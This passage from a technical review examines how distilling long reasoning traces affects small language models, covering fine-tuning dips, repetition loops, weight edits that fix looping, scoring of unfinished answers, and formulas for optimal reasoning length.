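Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so a drop in performance from fine-tuning might not matter if reinforcement learning reverses it. Luo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They compared three versions of each model, fine-tuned on 0, 8,000 or 128,000 long traces. Every version then went through reinforcement learning on about 8,000 maths problems, with easier problems for the 0.5B model. The models attempted each problem eight times and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

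Throughout reinforcement learning, the models first fine-tuned on 8,000 traces stayed less accurate and wrote longer answers than those without fine-tuning. For these models, a small amount of distillation was therefore worse than none, even as preparation for reinforcement learning.

Models fine-tuned on 128,000 traces improved faster during reinforcement learning and finished with the highest accuracy at all three sizes. The result is most surprising for the 0.5B model, which fine-tuning had left below its original score. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy by more than 60%, and it finished 13% above the baseline that had skipped fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the models gained only a little from reinforcement learning.

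The fine-tuned models' answers quickly became shorter. The limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt during this stage may have contributed, since an attempt without a final answer earned no reward. The models may have learned to finish within the limit as well as to reason better.

The better result from 128,000 traces could come from practice on many more maths problems rather than from the long reasoning in the traces. Fine-tuning a third group of models on short solutions to the same 128,000 problems would have distinguished between these explanations. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on short solutions limited the later gains from reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely that the long reasoning itself helped.

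### Long traces against short solutions

Li and colleagues asked whether a small model learns more from long traces or from short solutions to the same problems. They started with 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote the long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short solutions. They kept only the problems that both models solved. They then fine-tuned each of ten models once on the long traces and once on the short solutions, and averaged its scores on five maths tests: MATH, GSM8K, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

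They defined the long-trace gap as a model's average score after training on long traces minus its score after training on short solutions. A negative gap means that the short solutions worked better. The scores are percentages, and small mismatches come from rounding:

| Model | After long traces | After short solutions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
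| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

In both families, the gap is negative for models with up to 3 billion parameters and positive for models with at least 7 or 8 billion. Li and colleagues called this the Small Model Learnability Gap. They suggest that small models learn best from text similar to what they would write themselves, and that limited knowledge of the subject makes long traces harder to learn from.

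The evidence that the smallest models get worse is fairly strong. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored almost 11 points lower on MATH and 8 points lower on GSM8K after training on long traces, and both tests contain more than a thousand problems. The model size at which long traces start to help is less certain. AIME has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average. Qwen2.5-7B solved two more of them after training on long traces, which accounts for 1.3 points of its 1.7-point advantage.

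The way the models generated their answers may also have favoured short solutions. Li and colleagues always took the most probable next token, a setting Luo and colleagues avoided because it often makes models with long outputs repeat themselves.

A larger problem is that the table compares two fine-tuned versions of each model but omits the model's score before fine-tuning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 models with the original data and added the missing scores. Most of the models scored lower after fine-tuning, whichever teacher they learned from. So when short solutions gave better results than long ones, it was often because they lowered the score less. The instruction-tuned models had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and fine-tuning on a few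 thousand worked solutions may have damaged more of that ability than it added.

Luo's results also cast doubt on the idea that a model's small size always prevents it from learning from long traces. Li's models trained on 5,383 long traces, fewer than the 8,000 that produced the dip in Luo's experiment. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the largest negative gap in Li's experiment, but in Luo's it slightly exceeded its original score after training on 32,000 traces. It may have done poorly in Li's experiment because it trained on too few long traces.

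### Mixing long and short examples

Li and colleagues proposed a remedy called Mix Distillation, in which one fifth of the training examples are long traces and the rest are short solutions. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9% after training on the mixture, compared with 40.3% after training on long traces alone and 43.4% on short solutions alone. Llama-3.2-3B also did best with the mixture, at 35.1%. Answers averaged about 1,250 tokens after training on the mixture, compared with 3,385 after long traces and 576 after short solutions. On one problem, the model trained on long traces kept repeating itself, the one trained on short solutions gave a wrong answer, and the one trained on the mixture tried an alternative approach and answered correctly.

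Kajitsuka and colleagues found a flaw in this comparison. Training updates a model's parameters once per batch of examples, and the software for Mix Distillation used batches ten times as large as those in the software for ordinary distillation. Both went through the data twice, so the mixed training made only a tenth as many updates. Training tended to make the models worse in these experiments, so fewer updates could leave a model with a better score whatever data it trained on.

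They checked this with another of Li's mixtures, which combines solutions from a large and a small teacher instead of long and short solutions. When every method used the larger batches, Qwen2.5-7B did at least as well on MATH-500 when trained on the large teacher's solutions alone as when trained on the mixture. They did not test the mixture of long and short solutions this way, or any 3B model. Mixing may still help small models, but Li's scores don't show how much of the gain came from the data.

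### How the training settings affect the dip

Batch size also complicates Luo's results. The team used batches of 8 for the smallest training set and 128 for the largest two, and went through the smaller sets more often. The number of updates was therefore similar throughout, at about 4,000 for the set of 8,000 traces and 3,400 for the set of 220,000, so extra updates are unlikely to explain the models' recovery. But an update based on 8 traces depends more on the peculiarities of each one than an update based on 128, so some of the apparent benefit of more data could come from steadier updates.

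Luo's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was five times the rate Li used for models of similar size. Luo and colleagues chose their settings after a preliminary search but kept the same rate for all models and training sets. A lower rate might have made the dip shallower, especially with 8,000 traces.

The number of passes through the data, or epochs, can matter more than the number of traces. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) held the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how many different traces the models saw. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on two years of AIME and the science test GPQA after one pass through 51,200 traces, and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600 traces.

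Much of the difference came from unfinished answers. With a limit of 30,000 tokens, the model completed 24% of its answers after the single pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Repetition seems to have taught it to finish long traces. In a separate test with 16 passes, Olmo3-7B scored higher after training on traces with wrong final answers than after training on correct ones, with 40.0% against 37.3% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% against 23.4% on GPQA. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong traces may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more instructive.

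These results weaken the claim that 8,000 traces are too few to teach long reasoning, but they do not refute it for the smallest models. Kopiczko and colleagues tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and repetition worked least well for the smallest, Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 29.1% after 8 passes and fell to 12.4% after 128. All their models were base models, so fine-tuning could not damage any earlier instruction tuning. This may be why more repetition helped them, while fewer updates protected Kajitsuka and colleagues' instruction-tuned models. Li's results complicate this explanation, because small base models had an even larger disadvantage with long traces than instruction-tuned ones.

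### Evidence from outside mathematics

Kajitsuka and colleagues suspected that maths was a poor choice for studying distillation, because current small models have already trained on so much of it. They instead used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks such as sorting words, completing sequences of brackets and tracking objects as people swap them. They picked 15 tasks on which the teachers outscored the small models by more than 30 points on average, and trained each small model on every example that its teacher solved.

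Distillation now helped on most tasks. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged about 23% before training, 46.9% after learning from the short-answer teacher, and 49.1% after learning from QwQ, the long-trace teacher. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the short-answer teacher, by 83.1% to 82.6%. If long traces overwhelmed small models in general, we would expect the opposite results. Small models learned better from short solutions on only two of the ten tasks where distillation reliably helped.

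But the "long" answers here were much shorter than the traces of several thousand tokens in the maths experiments. The 0.5B model wrote 449 tokens per answer after training with the long-trace teacher and 299 after training with the other, so its answers were closer to ordinary worked solutions.

The effect also depended on the task. Training on the long-trace teacher's traces raised the 0.5B model's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic problems from 27% to 83%, but lowered it from 48% to 26% on a task that asks how many objects a list contains. Each result comes from one training run and about 100 test questions, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance.

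A similar dip and recovery occurred in programming. *TraceForge* (2026) reports a model's scores on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, at several points during training on a teacher's reasoning. The model reached 66.5% at step 600, fell to 33.5% at step 1,200 and was back at 64.6% by the end. Two repeat evaluations at the low point gave the same result. A developer who stopped training during the dip could wrongly conclude that distillation had failed. When the reasoning traces came from the student's own model family, accuracy rose with only small dips and ended at 68.3%, which supports Li's suggestion that models learn more easily from a familiar style.

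*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from the French company Mistral AI with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, the team added varying proportions of long reasoning traces to the fine-tuning data for the chat versions. Scores on science and maths tests improved as the proportion rose, but the answers also began to contain excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking, which the team considered unnatural in a general chat model. In the published example, the model interrupts its work on a problem about number bases several times with "wait" but still reaches the correct answer, 70.

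The company had more trouble with the 3B version of its separate reasoning models. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of short and long examples made it wordy and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. The team then trained it to match the probabilities that a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, gave to every possible next token, instead of only copying the tokens in the examples. These probabilities indicate which other continuations would have been reasonable. The change reduced the wordiness and made later reinforcement learning more stable. Liu and colleagues also found the 3B base model more sensitive to training settings than the 8B and 14B ones, so settings that work at one size may fail at another.

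## Reasoning that repeats itself and never reaches an answer

If a model is still writing its reasoning trace when it reaches the token limit, the user gets no answer, even if the model had already worked out the right one. In most of these cases the model has fallen into a loop. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on programming tasks with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Of the traces that used up the whole limit, 94% ended in a long passage that kept repeating word for word. Long traces without loops were also common. Of the traces that ran past 16,000 tokens but still led to an answer, 99% contained no loop.

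### How a trace gets stuck

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model distilled from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, got stuck in a loop on an AIME problem. In the problem, the letters A to L are paired at random, and each pair is put in alphabetical order to form a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings. It then kept rewording the point that each word has its letters in alphabetical order, until it was writing the same sentence endlessly. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that in other traces, too, the argument goes in circles before the wording repeats.

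Making progress required an insight, for example that no pair could consist of two letters after G. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and had both models continue it 50 times. GPT-5 classified 34 of the teacher's continuations as containing a useful insight, compared with one of the small model's.

The team explains this kind of loop with a simple model of training. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the next real step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The right step differs from problem to problem, and a weak student can't tell which of *n* possible steps is right. It therefore learns to give each step a probability of 0.7/*n* and restating a probability of 0.3. With five possible steps, each gets 14%, so the student is most likely to restate, even though the teacher usually moved forward.

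A low sampling temperature makes this worse. The software raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a lower temperature favours likely options more strongly. In this example, the chance of restating is 30% at a temperature of 1, 48% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2. At 0, the software always picks the most likely option, so the student restates every time. Real models sample tokens rather than whole steps, but the effect is similar. When Pipis and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1 in the letter problem, the number of continuations in which the small model had a useful insight rose from one to eight.

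As a model repeats a passage, it also assigns a higher probability to the same text coming next, perhaps because its training data contained repetitive passages. If a trace had a 10% chance of leaving the loop after each repetition, only 0.5% of traces would still be looping after 50 repetitions, compared with 95% if the chance were 0.1%. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) treats a loop with almost no chance of escape as locked, because the token budget will run out first.

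In some loops, the model repeats a mistake rather than avoiding a hard step. On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same error several more times. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a small model they trained on path-finding puzzles. The model solved 44% of the puzzles at a temperature of 0, where it kept returning to the same wrong paths, and about 99% with some randomness.

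### Small models and their teachers

To measure how often models loop, Pipis and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each problem from two years of AIME, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. These are the results at a temperature of 0:

| Model | Looping answers (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76 |
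| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 37 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of the OpenThinker3 models) | 4 |

A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. The difference in looping between OpenThinker3 and its teacher, QwQ, therefore suggests errors in what the students learned. The R1 models support the link between looping and model size, but they can't be compared with their teacher because the team did not test R1 itself.

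Looping depends on more than model size. The 32B distilled model looped nine times as often as QwQ, which is the same size. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its answers, more than the much smaller OpenThinker3-1.5B. Phi-4-reasoning often found an answer and then got stuck repeating that it would present the answer.

Twist and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models ran out of tokens less often on all their programming tests. But both teams' figures come from a temperature of 0, and most developers recommend a higher one. A higher temperature adds randomness, which can get a model out of a loop but doesn't make it better at choosing the next step. In Pipis's experiment, looping mostly disappeared at higher temperatures, although the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

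*Mellum2 Technical Report* notes that 4-billion-parameter Qwen models sometimes reasoned indefinitely, while larger models in the same families stopped more reliably. It suggests that the smallest models may not have had reinforcement learning on their own output. Such training might help, but a light round of reinforcement learning did not reduce looping in the Phi-4 family. Phi-4-reasoning-plus looped in 45% of its answers after this training.

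### A model that almost never finishes

Qwen3.5-0.8B is an extreme case. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) tested it in thinking mode on the 500 MATH-500 problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. In two runs, it finished its reasoning on only one or two problems, and its accuracy averaged 15.4%, compared with 41.0% with thinking off. Thinking is off by default, according to the copy of Alibaba's model card on the *Qwen3.5 0.8B ONNX* page.

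Syed repaired most of the damage with very little training. He had the model solve other maths problems with thinking off, kept its correct solutions, and rewrote them as short reasoning traces that ended properly. He then calculated which of the model's 873 million weights would most affect how well it reproduced these traces, and trained only those. Changing 140 weights raised accuracy in thinking mode to 39.0%, and changing 139,750 raised it to 45.5%. With 1,398 weights, accuracy reached 42.9% when Syed selected them this way but only 16.3% when they were chosen at random. When he trained the largest number of weights, random ones worked almost as well as selected ones.

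Most of the 140 weights multiply four internal values that barely change from one token to the next. If such a value stays near *μ*, changing its weights by *Δ* adds roughly *μΔ* at every token, whatever the text. The edit therefore works much like adding a constant vector. Syed tested this by training only the weights attached to these four values, calculating the vector this added in each of the first three layers, and adding those three vectors to the original model. On 96 problems, the model with the vectors scored 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the edited model and 11.5% for the original.

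The model must already have been able to solve many of these problems, because three fixed vectors cannot contain the solutions to hundreds of different problems. But the edits mostly restored what it could do without thinking. On GSM8K, the largest edit raised its thinking-mode score from 13.6% to 56.1%, close to the original model's 55.5% with thinking off.

The original model rarely reached a finished solution, but it could usually stop when given one. In 94% of the traces that the edited model finished, the original model gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability above one half at the point where the edited model stopped. The repair did not carry over to programming. On HumanEval, the edited model finished 36 of 164 traces, down from 61, with no significant change in accuracy.

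### The edit by GPT-6 Astra

Syed's work followed an MIT experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired the same model without gradient training, the usual way of adjusting weights. Kundu (2026) recounts in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that Astra traced the loops to one pattern in the model's internal values and edited 131,072 weights to counter it. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%.

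Syed reran Astra's edit under the same conditions, which included a penalty on tokens that had already appeared, and compared it with his own. He also combined Astra's edit with his 139,750-weight edit at half strength:

| Edit | Finished (%) | Correct among finished (%) | Finished and correct (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed, 1,398 weights | 87.6 | 52.2 | 45.7 | 6,861 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.8 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 21,966 |
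| Combined | 91.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 11,523 |

Astra's edit let the model reason at length, often for too long, while Syed's made it finish early and give more wrong answers. Which edit scores higher depends on the token limit. At 4,096 tokens, Syed's scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%.

The combined model scored 21 points higher than the original did with thinking off. Astra's edit didn't improve direct answers, scoring 37.2% with thinking off, so the gain seems to come from the reasoning itself. This suggests that even a model with fewer than a billion parameters can benefit from long traces if it finishes them. The size of the gain is less certain because the test with thinking off used different sampling settings, and Syed chose half strength as the best of three strengths on the same 500 problems. Quarter strength still scored 59.8%, though, and the remaining strength scored 49.7%.

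Other repairs also suggest that much of the ability was already there. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an edit to a single column of weights that raised the number of correct answers from 9 to 52 out of 128. Kundu had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 edit the model, and Claude's best version scored 58.1% on MATH-500, up from 6.7%. Claude changed how likely the model was to write "Wait" or end its reasoning, and made its choices more random, as a higher temperature would. The added randomness alone raised the score to about 21%. Kundu also let Claude edit Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model that rarely loops, and found no improvement.

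A model that finishes its reasoning more often doesn't always get more answers right. In *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026), GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B for questions about when events happen in a video. The edited model finished its reasoning on 863 answers, up from 768, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. Besides getting stuck, the model may lack the ability such tasks require.

### How to score an answer that never came

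Thinking can appear to help or hurt a model depending on whether researchers count unfinished answers as wrong or exclude them. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right when it answers directly. With thinking on, it finishes 60 answers, gets 36 of those right, and runs out of tokens on the other 40 questions. If researchers count the unfinished answers as wrong, thinking lowers accuracy from 40% to 36%. If they exclude them, accuracy is 36 out of 60, or 60%, and thinking appears to add 20 points.

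The second comparison is unfair because models tend to get stuck on harder questions. Pipis and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at hard AIME problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones. Suppose that, in the example, the model's direct answers were right on 33 of the 60 questions it finished when it reasoned and 7 of the 40 it didn't finish. Reasoning would then have gained three correct answers on the first group and lost seven on the second, so the whole loss would have come from unfinished answers.

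The relevant score for someone who needs an answer is 36%. The comparison on the 60 finished questions is more informative for judging whether long reasoning leads a model to wrong conclusions, but it doesn't show how the unfinished traces would have ended.

Syed's results depend heavily on how we score unfinished answers. Astra's edit scores 9 points higher than the combined one if we exclude them, but 10 points lower if we count them as wrong. A third option is to accept a correct answer that appears anywhere in an unfinished trace. The original model's 15.4% must include such answers, because it finished at most two traces per run and could not have scored above 0.4% if only finished answers could count as correct.

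Unfinished traces can also distort a graph of accuracy against length. *Know When to Stop* reports that, on hard problems, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model was right 88% of the time when it finished in under 2,000 tokens and 0.6% of the time when it wrote 10,000 to 25,000. Few traces had lengths in between. The drop seems to reflect a split between solved problems and failed searches more than a gradual loss of accuracy with each extra token.

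### Cheaper models that use more tokens

Even when a model reaches an answer, a long trace can cancel out the savings from choosing a cheaper model. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the listed prices per token of eight commercial models with their total bills on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of comparisons between two models on the same set of tasks, the model with the lower listed price cost more. The share was 32% in the revised version, which covers twelve sets, including tasks with many rounds of interaction.

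In the first version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but its total bill was 22% higher. It used about 209 million reasoning tokens, compared with 34 million for GPT-5.2. On one AIME problem, both models reached the correct answer by a similar method, but Gemini used 11,749 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461. When the team set the price of reasoning tokens to zero, there were 70% fewer cases in which the model with the lower listed price had the higher total bill.

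These results are about cost and do not show that longer reasoning made the cheaper models less accurate. Price is also only a rough sign of weakness, because it depends on a provider's costs and market position as well as the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found no simple relation between price and parameter count. Cheaper models also do not always write more. GPT-5 Mini's listed price was a seventh of GPT-5.2's, and its total bill was a tenth as large, partly because Chen and colleagues ran it at medium effort and GPT-5.2 at high.

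## How small errors add up over many steps

A reasoning trace can finish normally and still give a wrong answer because one step was wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer after *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ.

Small differences in *p* have a large effect on the chance of completing a long trace without a mistake. A model that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A model that gets 99.9% right has a 90% chance. The first model's chance falls to one half after 69 steps, and the second model's after about 690.

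This calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake and that *p* stays the same however many steps the model takes, so it may overstate the case for weaker models keeping their reasoning short. Splitting a problem into more steps can make each step more reliable. For example, a model that can't add 25 numbers at once may have little trouble adding two at a time.

### A formula for the optimal length

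Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, put both effects into one formula. They considered a sum with *T* additions that a model works out in *N* steps of equal size. At each step, the model has to write down the right part of the sum and then calculate it correctly. The chance of a correct final answer is

*A*(*N*) = *α* × [(1 − *T*/*C*) × (1 − *T*/(*NM*))]ᴺ

Here *C* is the number of additions in the hardest task that the model's training covers, and *T*/*C* is the chance that the model writes down the wrong part of the sum. *M* is the number of additions the model can manage in one step, a measure of its capability. Each step contains *T*/*N* additions, and the formula sets the chance of a wrong calculation at *T*/(*NM*). The constant *α* raises or lowers the whole curve without changing where it peaks.

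Taking more steps makes each calculation safer, but every step also multiplies the total by another number below 1. The first effect dominates when there are few steps and the second when there are many, so accuracy rises, peaks and then falls. To find the peak, we can take the logarithm of *A*(*N*) and set its slope to zero. If *a* stands for the calculation error rate *T*/(*NM*), this gives

ln(1 − *a*) + *a*/(1 − *a*) + ln(1 − *T*/*C*) = 0

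and the optimal length is

*N*\* = *TZ*/(*M*(*Z* + 1)), with *Z* = W₋₁(−(1 − *T*/*C*)/e)

W₋₁ is one branch of the Lambert W function. It gives the number *w*, below −1, for which *w* × eʷ equals the number in brackets.

The condition for the peak depends on *a* and *T*/*C*, but not separately on *M*, so every model does best at the same calculation error rate on a given task. A weaker model needs smaller steps, and therefore more of them, to get down to that rate.

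Take a sum with 24 additions, a 1% chance of writing down the wrong part at each step, and *α* = 1. The best calculation error rate is then about 13%. A model with *M* = 20 reaches it with about 9 steps, and a model with *M* = 60 with about 3. These are their chances of a correct answer, in percent:

| Steps | Weaker model (*M* = 20) | Stronger model (*M* = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 63 |
| 9 | 25 | 61 |
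| 20 | 24 | 55 |
| 40 | 20 | 45 |
| 100 | 11 | 25 |

The paper's own derivation would put *α* at about 0.62 here, which lowers every score by the same proportion.

The weaker model's accuracy peaks later and much lower because it takes nine steps, compared with the stronger model's three, at the same error rate per step. With a harder sum of 48 additions, the weaker model's optimal length rises from about 9 steps to 14. The best step size also grows, from 2.6 additions to 3.5, so the number of steps doesn't double.

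### Which model loses more from extra steps

In this example, excess length reduces the stronger model's accuracy more. From each model's best length to 40 steps, accuracy falls 18 points for the stronger model and 5 for the weaker one, which means they lose 29% and 21% of their correct answers. Far beyond their best lengths, both models lose about 1% of their remaining correct answers with every extra step.

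Both models decline equally fast because the formula gives them the same chance of writing down the wrong part of the sum. Wu and colleagues made this assumption after training small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with different numbers of layers. The smallest and largest versions were about equally good at predicting the text of the next sub-problem. But the versions ranged only from 5 to 9 layers, and a weak language model might write down the wrong part of a problem more often than a strong one.

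If the weaker model in the example wrote down the wrong part 3% of the time instead of 1%, its accuracy would peak at 22% with 6 steps and fall to 9% by 40 steps. It would still lose fewer percentage points than the stronger model, but it would lose 60% of its correct answers. Whether long traces hurt weak models more therefore depends heavily on this error rate, which the theory assumes is the same for both models.

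Wu and colleagues also extend their argument to error rates that follow other curves. For these, they prove only that the optimal length has a lower limit, and that this limit falls as models become more capable. The optimal length itself might not fall.

### Measured optimal lengths

The team tested the theory on its GPT-2 models, using a control token to set how many additions the model did per step. As the number of steps increased, accuracy rose and then fell. It peaked at more steps for harder sums and at fewer steps for models with more layers, as the formula predicts.

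On sums with 24 additions, one of these models scored 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Reinforcement learning then led it to choose 5 steps more and more often. The scores show that too many steps can do harm, but the formula doesn't fully explain them, because it predicts that each step is safer when it is smaller. If errors were independent, the model would have got 99.2% of its steps right when it used 5 steps and 98.4% when it used 24. It was apparently less reliable at single additions than at groups of about five, perhaps because it had to keep track of a longer text.

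Wu and colleagues tested ordinary language models by sampling 60 solutions per question from Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of the MATH collection. They varied solution length by showing the models worked examples with three levels of detail, and counted each line of a solution as a step. The optimal length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. The trend was similar on science and maths questions from MMLU.

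These figures are rough because each model answered only 30 randomly chosen questions and the team grouped the solutions into bins five lines wide. Different bins also drew on different questions, so the long solutions may have come from harder questions.

The gap between solutions of the best length and the longest solutions grew with model size, reaching up to 40 points at 72 billion parameters. This fits the formula's prediction that stronger models lose more points. But the team chose the best length after seeing the scores, and with so few questions, luck probably inflated some of the peak scores.

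In the same study, the 1.5B model's optimal length rose with difficulty across 100 questions, with a correlation of 0.57. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) examined which kind of difficulty matters by testing 15 models on ten tasks that a simple machine could solve by moving between a fixed set of states. For example, to decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, the machine needs two states, "even" and "odd", and one move per bit.

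Accuracy again peaked at an intermediate length. The correlation between this length and the number of moves a problem required averaged 0.80, compared with only 0.23 for the number of states. Longer traces therefore seem to help mainly when a problem has many steps that depend on each other. When Lee and colleagues used these relationships to predict the best length and kept only answers close to it, accuracy rose by 0 to 3.8 points, depending on the model.

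Their results also limit the rule that stronger models need fewer steps. Reasoning models reached their peak accuracy at longer lengths than ordinary instruction-tuned models, even though the reasoning models tended to be more accurate. The rule may hold for models of different sizes with similar training, but it doesn't hold across different kinds of training. Lee and colleagues also don't explain why accuracy drops after the peak. In principle, a model could keep confirming a correct state forever without losing accuracy.

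The two trends alone also don't show that error accumulation is the cause. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also predicts that harder tasks need longer traces and stronger models need shorter ones, but for a different reason. In its theory, short traces fit the training data too poorly, while long ones fit it too closely and work less well on new problems. Larger models are more prone to fitting the data too closely, so they end up with shorter traces.

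### Smaller steps and added reflection

Li and colleagues' small models learned more from short solutions than from long traces. Weaker models could still need more steps, since a longer trace doesn't necessarily divide the problem into smaller ones. The extra length may come from rechecks and restarts. A small model may need nine short calculations where a large one needs three, yet gain nothing from going over all nine again.

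The formula can represent this difference. In the example above, the weaker model has a 25% chance of success with nine steps. Suppose it adds nine rechecks that correct nothing, and each has a 1% chance of introducing an error. Its chance of success falls to 23%, because the extra text adds risk without making any calculation easier. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' arithmetic test, in which their fine-tuned models wrote far more about the same sums and got fewer right.

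Wu and colleagues treat reflection, checking and backtracking as ways of dividing up a task, so their formula counts a useful smaller step the same as a pointless recheck. Their training experiment, however, supports the idea that step size matters. A 6-layer model trained only on solutions of the optimal length beat a 9-layer model trained on solutions of mixed lengths, and its advantage grew on harder sums.

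The best training examples for a small language model might therefore contain more steps than a large model needs, but little reflection. Li's comparison of long traces with short solutions can't test this because the two differed in both style and amount of reflection.

### Choosing among many options

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, a University of Pennsylvania paper, explains the optimal length without assuming that errors grow in proportion to step size. It treats reasoning as a series of choices. Answering directly means choosing among all possible answers at once, while each step of a trace only narrows them down.

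According to one analysis, the chance of a wrong choice grows in proportion to *m*^(2/*d*), where *m* is the number of options and *d* is the number of independent ways in which the model's internal representation of the text varies. The proposed reason is that more options crowd the same space, so the model has to separate cases that lie closer together. If a task has *K* possible answers and the model reaches one through *n* steps with *m* options each, then *K* = *m*ⁿ, and the total error is at most proportional to *n* × *m*^(2/*d*).

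Suppose a task has 10,000 possible answers and *d* is 4. The relative error, which is useful only for comparing the rows, changes with the number of steps as follows:

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 21.3 |

Fractional numbers of options describe traces in which several routes lead to the same answer, so each step narrows down the answers less than its number of branches suggests. For any *K*, the error is lowest when each step has e^(*d*/2) options, or about 7.4 in this example. The optimal number of steps is (2/*d*) × ln *K*, or 4.6 here.

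The value e^(*d*/2) is also a threshold for whether further thinking helps. If a task has fewer options per step than this, spreading it over more steps raises the error. With *d* = 4, a task with four steps and three options at each has a relative error of 6.9, and spreading it over eight steps raises this to 10.5. If a task has more options per step than the threshold, extra steps help until the number of options per step falls to the threshold.

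According to the team, weaker models capture fewer of the relevant differences between texts, so they have a lower *d*, a lower threshold and a greater optimal length. On a task with five options per step, the theory predicts that doubling the number of steps would reduce the error of a weaker model (*d* = 2) by 11% but increase that of a stronger model (*d* = 4) by 34%.

The team cites Wu and colleagues' results as evidence on model size. Its own experiments with language models show only that intermediate lengths often work best. The team gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a series of prompts, from one that asked only for the important steps to one that asked the model to check every step twice. The longest answers therefore contained more checking as well as a finer division of the problem. Error was lowest at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and MATH-500.

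On AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear optimal reasoning length in the hardest of four groups, even though the researchers had chosen the groups to give the clearest signal. They acknowledge that their experiments do not definitively prove that an optimal length exists.

### How fast accuracy falls as problems grow

Both theories leave open how quickly real models of different sizes accumulate errors. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They gave five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, four simple tasks that could be made any size: adding up a list of whole numbers, checking whether brackets matched, deciding whether a string had an even number of 1s, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The problems had between 2 and 500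 items, with 100 problems at each size.

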